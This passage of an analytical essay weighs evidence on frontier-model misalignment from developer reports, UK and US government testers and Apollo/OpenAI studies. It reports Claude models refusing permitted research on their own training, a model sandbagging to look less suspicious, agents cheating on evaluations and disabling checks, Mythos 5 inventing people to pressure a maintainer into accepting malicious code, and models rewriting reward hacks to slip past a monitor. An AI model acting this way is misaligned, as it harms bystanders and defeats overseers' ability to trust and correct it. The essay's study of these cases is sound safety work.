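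Anthropic rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" for Opus 5.5, after describing it in July as "very low" for another model, Claude Fable 5. Such ratings are harder to check than counts. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively accepts "low" for a later model but complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel. He also disputes Anthropic's conclusion about how much that model speeds up AI research, and can point to a separate estimate by METR. But an outsider disputing the misalignment rating has to argue mostly from evidence that Anthropic selected.

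### What happened during training

Developers are even more often the only source of evidence about training. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error gave the scoring code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a few science and mathematics environments. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

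METR had asked about this kind of pressure on written reasoning in its review of the Opus 4 report. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets. A user who saw only the finished model could not have discovered any of this.

OpenAI reports a related change in Astra with no known cause. Astra is much better than Sol at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and this ability grew during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen with earlier models. The company is "fairly confident" that it applied no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture did not cause the change. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, doubts the second point because Astra uses recurrent depth, a new technique in which a network passes information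 through the same layers repeatedly. Training another Astra the same way but without recurrent depth would help test this suspicion.

Anthropic has published a test of its own reward-hacking detector. It ran a key part of its training monitor on a set of realistic hacks, and the monitor caught about 90 per cent of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. In one of the missed hacks, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor had caught. The model never got a hack below the alarm threshold with a single attempt, but it succeeded with about 40 per cent of them when it had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against this monitor.

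Anthropic also describes a training change that it believes improved conduct. After seeing early versions of Mythos Preview misbehave in internal use, it added reinforcement learning environments that tempt the model to give itself extra permissions, delete things carelessly or go beyond its task, and penalise it when it does. In some of them, the misconduct has already happened when the model takes over, and training rewards it for admitting what went wrong. Finishing the task earns no reward, so the model has no incentive to misbehave more discreetly to finish it.

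Anthropic did not copy the situations where staff had seen the misconduct in training, and it says that any later improvement in those situations must therefore come from generalisation. It calls the changes made after the severe incidents some of its most effective training interventions. This causal claim is plausible, but Anthropic also thinks that badly built environments may have contributed to the original misconduct, and it has been fixing those separately. Both the interventions and the fixes could have contributed to better behaviour in later versions.

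OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that, according to retrospective testing, the production safeguards of the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The agents were running in an evaluation without those safeguards. The claim may be right, but to check it, an outsider would need the agents, the safeguards as they stood in July and a reconstruction of the attack.

### Models that stay inside the company

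System cards mostly describe models that a company has decided to release, and a model that does badly enough in internal tests may never get one. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

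The decision is evidence that OpenAI's tests can produce a bad result and that a bad result can stop a product, which must have been a loss for the company. It is much weaker evidence about the model. "Not reliably" could mean that the model failed in one run in ten or one in ten thousand, and the tests could have been harder or easier than those Astra had passed a few weeks earlier. Without the test design and results, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-6.1 was worse than its predecessor or whether OpenAI had raised its standard.

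Some models are meant only for internal use from the start, so customers and academics can't test them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of one such model, Model 2, as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5".

Staff accounts fill a little of the gap. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn...* relays an Axios report citing more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models that concealed how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow releases, and one from Anthropic said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The number of sources makes their accounts hard to dismiss, but some of them may have been describing the same few tests. The accounts also lack the rates or test conditions that a system card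 would give.

### Would Anthropic have noticed a misaligned Mythos Preview?

A company could report everything it sees and still miss the most important problem. In a July 2026 analysis for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Alexa Pan asked whether Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview would have detected a misaligned model. Anthropic explains enough of its reasoning for a reader to see where that reasoning could fail.

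The company separately estimates whether the model would attempt something seriously harmful, such as sabotaging safety research or planting a weakness in code for a later model to use, and whether an attempt would get past monitoring and security. It puts the combined risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". It claims only "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview would not attempt such harm.

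Anthropic starts from the fact that neither tests nor internal use revealed any consistent harmful goals in Mythos Preview. This could mean that the model has no such goals, that it has hidden them, or that nobody has put it in a situation that brought them out. Anthropic argues that the second and third explanations are unlikely, which leaves the first.

As evidence against hiding, the developer points out that Mythos Preview is bad at keeping secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, it succeeded about 3.8 per cent of the time when it wrote long reasoning, up from roughly zero for earlier models. Mythos Preview also failed to keep a password secret through long conversations.

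These tests put the secret in the model's instructions, though, which may be harder for a model to conceal than a goal it acquired in training. A model that wanted to seem harmless would also have a reason to do badly on them. Anthropic thinks such deliberate underperformance is unlikely, partly because the model would have to fake a believable trend across model generations, but cannot rule it out. In one run of a different test, Mythos Preview had several unfairly good answers and submitted a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious.

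Anthropic relies mainly on its own employees' use of the model to argue against the third explanation, that nobody elicited the goals. Real work is not a test that the model could detect, and it probably includes many of the opportunities a harmful model would want. This is strong evidence about ordinary work at Anthropic in early 2026. It is weaker evidence about rare circumstances, or about what would happen if the company changed the tools around the model. Getting this evidence required deploying the model internally, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not know how much risk Mythos Preview posed when it first did so.

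Anthropic tested its alignment audit on a model it had trained to insert faults into code only after working through several sessions with the same external memory file. The audit did not detect the model. Anthropic says its audits had found the misaligned models in all earlier exercises of this kind.

Anthropic replies that nothing in its current internal use would trigger the behaviour, that its deployment monitoring catches the faults, and that its training monitor detects the data used to create the model. The first two points are reasonable but limited. The third helps only if real misalignment comes from data that looks bad. Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic lists several ways a model could become misaligned without leaving a detectable trace in that data, such as harmful patterns that survive from pretraining.

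The missed model shows that *d*, the chance of detection in the earlier calculation, can be close to zero for at least one kind of disposition, but not how common such dispositions are. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi similarly argues that a misaligned model would pass all of Anthropic's evaluations using fairly simple strategies if it happened to learn them unnoticed, but is confident that Mythos Preview is what Anthropic thinks it is. That seems fair. The assessment makes frequent, clumsy misconduct unlikely, but the case against rare or well-hidden misconduct depends much more on beliefs about how training works.

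Anthropic words its claims about later models more strongly. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that models are better at covert action, and more often aware of tests, than Anthropic believes.

### How far to discount what developers report

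The argument for discounting this evidence is that the companies profit from good results, decide what the public sees, and use tests that share designers and grading models. All three points are largely true, but how much they should count against a result depends on the claim.

Commercial interest gives a company reasons to stop looking for problems once the results are good, and to describe mixed results favorably. Such a description can mislead even when the data are sound. Anthropic explained how Mythos Preview could be both its best-aligned model and its riskiest by comparing it to an experienced mountain guide, who leads clients to more dangerous places than a novice would. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects that this makes the danger sound like something people choose, and instead compares the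 public to passengers on an aircraft and AI to the engine.

The companies have, however, published things that hurt them. OpenAI said in its summary of Astra's safety that the model had become harder to monitor. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes a blunter passage from the system card: if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Anthropic disclosed the training error and the failed audit, and thezvi lists further admissions in the August report, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A company also has a selfish reason to look for faults in an agent that its engineers use every day.

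Admissions like these deserve more weight than reassurances, because the company gains less from inventing them. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra* ranks OpenAI's seven safety claims by how credible they seem. The top two are admissions that Astra has reached a critical level of hacking ability and that it has become harder to monitor. Neither is wholly against OpenAI's interest, since a claim of dangerous ability also advertises ability. Admitting one fault also does not make the rest of a document reliable. If OpenAI could not catch covert underperformance, some of its other test results become less certain. Transformer reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is "very worried" that Astra does underperform on safety tasks it dislikes. This is one employee's concern and not a company finding, but he is better placed than most people to judge.

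Developers' control over publication is the more serious difficulty, because readers cannot correct for results they don't know about. Anthropic removes passages from its risk reports to protect its intellectual property or to avoid helping attackers. It shows the removed text to some outside reviewers and asks them whether each removal is justified. Readers without that access can judge what is missing only from the reviewers' comments.

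OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, commits the company to a process for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment. It came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The commitment should make it harder for OpenAI to quietly drop a bad result. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI's own staff find and investigate the cases, so an outsider could not easily tell if OpenAI had left one out.

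Defenders of developer evidence can also argue that much of it has no alternative source. If Anthropic had not reported the error in 8 per cent of training episodes, the public would have had no account of it at all. This is a good reason to want developers to keep publishing and to avoid punishing those that publish most, but it doesn't make an unchecked claim more likely to be true.

The third premise, shared tests and graders, is the easiest to see in the documents. A GPT model judged whether OpenAI's simulated Codex runs looked real, and another looked for signs that Astra was gaming its tests. Claude models monitor Claude, score its behaviour in audits and, in the August report, review Anthropic's risk assessment. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that agreement among evaluators from one model family may reflect shared assumptions.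 It adds that this shows only that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

Anthropic tries to check its graders by hand. For Mythos Preview, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose by random sampling or other methods that did not rely on a model's scores. They found few important misses and no sign that the graders were concealing the model's misconduct. This check helps mainly with conduct common enough to appear in a sample of that size, and would almost certainly miss an event that occurs in two completions per million.

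Comparisons between two models are more reliable than absolute rates, because a grader that misses a third of each model's misconduct leaves the ratio between them unchanged. OpenAI's strongest claims about Astra are comparisons of this kind. But the ratio is distorted if one model's misconduct is harder to recognise than the other's, and Astra's less revealing chain of thought is a specific reason to suspect this in the Codex replay.

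## What government testers have found

Government testers can fill some of the gaps in developers' evidence, especially when a company lets them test a model with its safeguards switched off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has produced most of their published work on how agents behave. It has recorded agents attacking real people, and its result for GPT-6 Astra was in the opposite direction from OpenAI's own tests. But AISI knows little about how companies train their models, so it can rarely establish why an agent misbehaved.

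### A search for sabotage

An AI company that assigns safety research to its own agents needs to know whether an agent would secretly sabotage the work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for such sabotage in OpenAI's GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

Each model worked as a research assistant in a fictional version of an AI company, on tasks such as generating training data, summarising the results of training experiments, or choosing a monitor for a product's traffic. The researchers varied the task, the purpose of the research, whether the work would change the assistant itself or another model, and whether a user was present. Some purposes were ordinary, such as improving a model's mathematics. Others were meant to be provocative, such as making a model less inclined to preserve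 itself or to report suspected wrongdoing to the authorities. The researchers chose these after seeing how Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier checkpoint of Opus 4.5 reacted to such topics.

The tests ran on Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic. In Petri, one language model, the evaluator (here Sonnet 4.5), writes the user's messages and makes up the results of the agent's tool calls. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach if the agent refuses or mentions being tested. By default, the evaluator tended to give the agent suspiciously convenient tools. AISI therefore added a detailed imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built by inspecting the requests the real program sends.

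A grading model flagged a small share of the trajectories as sabotage. Researchers read some of these and judged every one a false alarm, usually because the agent had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice. They found no sabotage by any of the four models. But with no confirmed cases, they had little to tune the grader on, so nobody knows how much sabotage it would have missed. They also acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that it wouldn't be caught.

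The testers did find that Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to do the research. The reasons they gave were that it would reduce a model's autonomy, that it involved them in their own training, or that the changes were broad enough to need a human's approval. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. The purpose of the research had the largest effect on refusals, while telling a model that the work would change the model itself made no overall difference. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help an AISI researcher format the text of these scenarios. An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because the user knows about it, but it also leaves less work in which testers could observe sabotage.

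AISI used two methods to check whether the models knew they were being tested. The first was to count how often they raised the possibility unprompted. Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7 per cent of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. The corresponding figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. GPT-5 never did, but AISI could not read its reasoning.

In the other check, AISI gave a model pairs of trajectories, one from its staff's real work with Claude Code and one from the simulation, and asked which was the test. On ordinary tasks the most accurate model, Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so the simulated tools and users were fairly convincing. The models did much better on the sabotage scenarios, because the sensitive subject revealed which was the test. AISI argues that this clue may be unavoidable, and that it matters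 less if an agent would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use. That seems right, but it is hard to confirm while companies rarely give agents such tasks.

AISI wrote the scenarios and read the transcripts itself. Anthropic supplied the snapshot, access to its models' reasoning, the original version of Petri and the evaluator model, so the earlier warning about shared tools applies.

### Cheating in the tests themselves

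AISI has found misconduct more easily in its hacking tests. In these tests, an agent must follow a set of rules while breaking into a simulated system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by breaking those rules or going outside the task. Every model tested attempted to cheat in some runs. Agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines other than their target, and probed the test software for the answer.

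One test had a configuration error that made it impossible to solve. The agent kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

AISI used a language model to label cheating in the trajectories. Unlike with the sabotage grader, AISI could test this model against real examples that staff had identified by hand, and so estimate how much cheating it missed. AISI still treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds.

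When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited, they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Models also often cheated without discussing it in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions that involved cheating. Developers who monitor their agents mainly by reading this reasoning, as OpenAI did when it replayed its employees' Codex tasks, could miss much of the cheating.

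More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less than weaker ones. AISI infers that training techniques, not just ability, affect how much a model cheats. This is plausible, but AISI drew this causal conclusion by comparing finished models that differ in many ways at once.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and mainly tests what models can do. An overview from NIST (2026) lists tests of general ability, of skills that matter for national security, and of how well agents resist attacks, along with quick evaluations of Chinese models. The attack tests have some bearing on conduct, since a hijacked agent may do harm, but they measure what an outsider can make an agent do rather than what it does on its own initiative.

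CAISI searched its old test records for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a December 2025 write-up by Hamin and Edelman, reports how often cheating produced a successful solution. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, this happened in at least 0.3 per cent of records, mostly because agents looked up answers online. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, agents found newer versions of the code in 0.1 per cent of records and disabled the checks in 0.2 per cent. The rate reached 4.8 per cent on an internal test where agents crashed the server instead of exploiting a particular software flaw as intended.

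These percentages aren't directly comparable with AISI's more alarming finding that every model cheats, because CAISI counted successful cheating and AISI counted attempts. CAISI also gives its rates by benchmark and not by model, so they are better evidence of which tests are easy to cheat on than of which agents are inclined to cheat. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss behaviour this infrequent, and recommends using AI tools to read the records in full.

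### Attacks on people outside the test

In July 2026, agents in an AISI hacking exercise took 19 actions against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, and the actions occurred in 10 of those runs. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the programs that block dangerous hacking activity in released products. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

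In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

By these figures, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent) and Sol in 1 of 35. The runs were not independent, though. One agent left messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left there. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe no legitimate solution existed. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent acted the same way even when it had all the instructions it needed.

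AISI had its own interest in this case because its decisions had made the attacks possible. It admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and it asked METR for an outside review. OpenAI points out in its own account that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, which AISI also lists as a possible cause. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic blamed both the security controls and its model's behaviour.

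Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it believed this by replaying the incident. The researchers summarised the run up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, using the kind of summary that agents rely on in long jobs. They added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, then let the model continue with simulated tools. They also asked it directly about the maintainer.

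With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it gave that answer more often but continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5's arguments for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. The researchers listed 15 kinds of unsound argument, all favouring the conclusion that would let the model continue, a pattern AISI calls "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 used these arguments more than the other models tested, including less capable Claude models, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

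The replay tested a cause experimentally, because the researchers changed what the model had read and kept the rest of the situation the same. It shows that something other than ignorance of the facts kept Mythos 5 attacking, but it cannot show how the model came to behave this way. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion helps to finish the task, but they call their evidence relatively indirect because they lack information about the training. AISI has retrained open-weight models to study such causes, but it cannot retrain Mythos 5.

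### A result that disagrees with OpenAI's

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI built a simulated test of the conduct it had seen in July. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would try to reach a target by planting malicious code in software that the target uses, which is called a supply-chain attack. The test used 100 different hacking exercises. In most of them, the agent began with a summary of failed attempts and what looked like an accidental connection to the internet. An AISI version of Petri, usually run by Claude Opus 5, simulated every response from the internet.

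Astra tried to plant malicious code in an outside project in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off throughout. AISI thinks they would have blocked much of this behaviour, so the figures measure how the models behave without the product's safeguards.

OpenAI had ranked the two newer models in the opposite order, describing Astra as stronger than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In the company's planted-target test, only Sol mounted any substantial attacks. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI's test put a forbidden target in the surrounding test system, while AISI's offered an indirect route through strangers after the direct routes had failed. Astra may have learned to avoid one kind of trespass and not the other. To its credit, OpenAI included results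 from an early version of AISI's test in Astra's system card.

Another explanation is that Astra doubted AISI's simulation was real. It often raised this doubt and sometimes gave it as a reason to go ahead. Souly and colleagues think these doubts may account for some of the attacks, but they also give reasons not to dismiss the result. Astra sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. Some of its evidence of fakery was mistaken. For example, it counted 63 characters in a code that had the correct 64. Attacking anything outside the exercise also broke its instructions, whether or not the target existed.

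In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early testing, it reached the final step of the attack in 26 of 50 runs. Adding one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, reduced this to 4 of 49. This is useful to anyone who writes instructions for agents, but 8 per cent is still a high failure rate for such a clear rule.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. It always got the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs it treated that reply as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A count of how often agents ask before acting would therefore have made Astra look the most careful of the three.

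In November 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues published results from the same kind of test on eight models, again with the classifiers off. Claude Opus 5 ran the simulation and classified the results for every model, including itself. The last column gives the main reason each model wrote down when it did not go through with an attack.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
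|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
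| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 4.8 might have scored worse if it could handle more text, since 153 of its 200 runs reached its limit. Of the two models that scored zero, Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it would be difficult. If those reasons are the real ones, GPT-5.5 might well attack in a setting where attacking was easier.

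### How much zero cases can show

Suppose an agent misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no misconduct in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate *p* at which the chance of seeing no cases in *n* runs is 5 per cent. Any higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95 times in 100. For large *n* the bound is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The upper bound is about 1 per cent for Opus 5.5, which had 300 runs without a case, and 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.5, which had 500.

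A single case would not have raised this upper bound much. Mythos 5.1 had one case in 300 runs, which gives an upper bound of 1.6 per cent, so the test cannot show whether Opus 5.5 behaves better than Mythos 5.1. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a case. Even a rate that low would matter to a company that gives its agents thousands of jobs a day.

These bounds assume independent runs, but AISI ran each of 100 scenarios three times with Opus 5.5 and five times with GPT-5.5. An agent that behaves well in a scenario once will probably do so again, so a repeat run adds less evidence than a new scenario would. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. Nobody can estimate *ρ* when every result is zero, so the middle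 row below is only an illustration.

| Correlation between runs of one scenario | Upper bound for Opus 5.5 | Upper bound for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 1 (always the same outcome) | 3.0% | 3.0% |

In the worst case, GPT-5.5's 200 extra runs add no information. The scenarios are also related to one another, because a language model wrote all of them from the same guidance. If they amounted to only 20 distinct situations, and the agent always behaved the same way in each, the bound would be about 14 per cent.

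Graders that miss misconduct raise the bound further. If a grader catches only half of all misconduct, 300 independent clean runs would still be consistent with a misconduct rate as high as 2 per cent. This is especially worrying for the sabotage study, where AISI had no known cases to check the grader against. It matters less here, because the same procedure caught hundreds of attacks by Mythos 5.

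AISI designed these scenarios to provoke attacks, so a model's attack rate in ordinary work is probably well below its rate in the test. The calculation cannot show this, because its bound applies only to situations like those tested. It also does not account for a model that behaves well because it recognises the test.

### Why the newer Claude models did better

Among Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 attacked in 60 per cent of runs of this test, Mythos 5.1 in one run in 300, and Opus 5.5 in none. Better training is an obvious explanation for the drop, but the newer models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs.

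AISI says it cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' behaviour. Unlike AISI, Anthropic knows what it changed in training, but that knowledge would not show which explanation is right, because a change in training could have made the models better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both.

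Ticong reports that Anthropic's own tests found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic and the government testers agree that Mythos 5.1 behaves better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic's rate for Mythos 5.1 is about a hundred times the government testers' rate. They used different scenarios and may have counted different actions. Their agreement that the model improved is useful evidence, but neither percentage measures how often the model would do harm in customers' use, and Anthropic warns against reading its figure that way.

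### Testing by permission

AISI needed models with their classifiers switched off for the hacking tests, and it needed the full written reasoning for several models. It gets both under voluntary agreements, and in September 2026 it became clear how easily a company could withhold them.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let AISI test the model beforehand, although it had given access to similar American organisations. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Claude Fable 5.1, which uses the same underlying model, was generally available but blocks some of the work that vetted researchers can do with Mythos.

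Anthropic did not reply to ITPro before the article appeared. Ticong reports that the company said it was working to expand access to Mythos 5.1. In a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI said Anthropic had made clear at the time of release that no organisation outside the United States had the model. So Anthropic had not singled AISI out, but AISI did not explain the restriction in the letter. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites earlier Bloomberg reporting that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

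Later that month, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that this request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but neither AISI's letter nor Anthropic's reported statement confirms this. AISI had tested OpenAI's Astra before its release in the same month, so any general ban already in place when Mythos 5.1 came out did not cover OpenAI.

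The United States then changed its position. On 12 October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked how long this would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

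AISI did eventually test Mythos 5.1, with its classifiers off and its reasoning visible, and in November published the result of a single attack in 300 runs. That result gives no sign that Anthropic had been hiding a badly behaved model. But it came two months after the launch, too late to influence the model's launch safeguards. The public learned about the missing test from a newspaper. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nothing in the British system requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a company declines to provide a model before release.

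## What independent evaluation organisations have found

AISI showed that Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking even when it had good evidence that its target was a real person, but could not show what in its training led it to do so. Apollo Research has come closer to answering such questions because OpenAI let it study unreleased checkpoints and retrained models for their joint experiments. METR has mostly measured finished models, though in August 2026 it also investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents. Neither Apollo nor METR could have done this work without OpenAI's cooperation, so the terms of that cooperation matter as much as the results.

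### Training a model not to act covertly

In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues. The researchers tested whether training could reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Examples include secretly breaking a rule and doing badly on a test on purpose. They used covert actions as a stand-in for scheming, which is the secret pursuit of goals the developer did not intend and is much harder to observe.

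OpenAI retrained its models o3 and o4-mini with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts. Here the rules prohibited covert action and strategic deception. Each model first learned to imitate examples whose reasoning applied the rules. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it according to the judgement of a grading model that had access to the rules. The researchers tested the models before and after this training on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, many of them from Apollo. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

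This supports a causal claim better than most published evidence about safety training, because the team compared each model with a version of itself that differed only in the extra training. It is less clear how the training worked. The models often wrote that they were probably in a test. Hobbhahn (2025), an Apollo researcher, reports in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert behaviour increased when the team removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. The training might therefore have made the models less willing to act covertly, better at noticing tests, or both.

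A rough calculation suggests that awareness is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Suppose that before the extra training o3 recognised one run in five as a test and never acted covertly in those runs (both assumptions are invented). It would then have acted covertly in about 16 per cent of the remaining runs. For awareness alone to bring the overall rate down to 0.4 per cent, o3 would have had to recognise more than 97 per cent of runs as tests after the training. That seems high, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and nobody has a good measure of unwritten awareness.

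### Where the awareness came from

Apollo and OpenAI then looked for when this awareness appeared in o3's training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, examined a stretch of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training and was meant only to make the model more capable. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this training contained no alignment tasks. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

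The two researchers also tracked metagaming, their term for a broader pattern of reasoning about graders or overseers who are not part of the scenario. For example, a model's reasoning might address whether hidden tests will catch a shortcut. Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in one test metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

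Later training, including safety training, had different effects in different tests. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent in the last capability checkpoint to 2.7 per cent in the released o3, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing its metagaming down. In another test, where the model learns that a high score will have unwelcome consequences, such as OpenAI not deploying it, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and deliberate underperformance from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

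Outsiders can argue about what these records mean because the two researchers published some of them. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay on LessWrong, rereads the transcripts and disputes that they show metagaming. The percentages are harder for outsiders to dispute because they come from a grading model's verdicts on checkpoints that only OpenAI holds. A comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes the two researchers as saying that reasoning about reward also rose when more capability training followed safety training, but that they had not investigated this in depth. Developers alternate between the two kinds of training, so it could be important to know how much of the earlier safety training survives.

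### Does the model follow its grader or its developer?

A model that pursues a high score will behave the same as one that pursues its developer's intent, as long as the grader rewards that intent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a second joint study by Apollo and OpenAI, distinguished the two by changing what the model believed.

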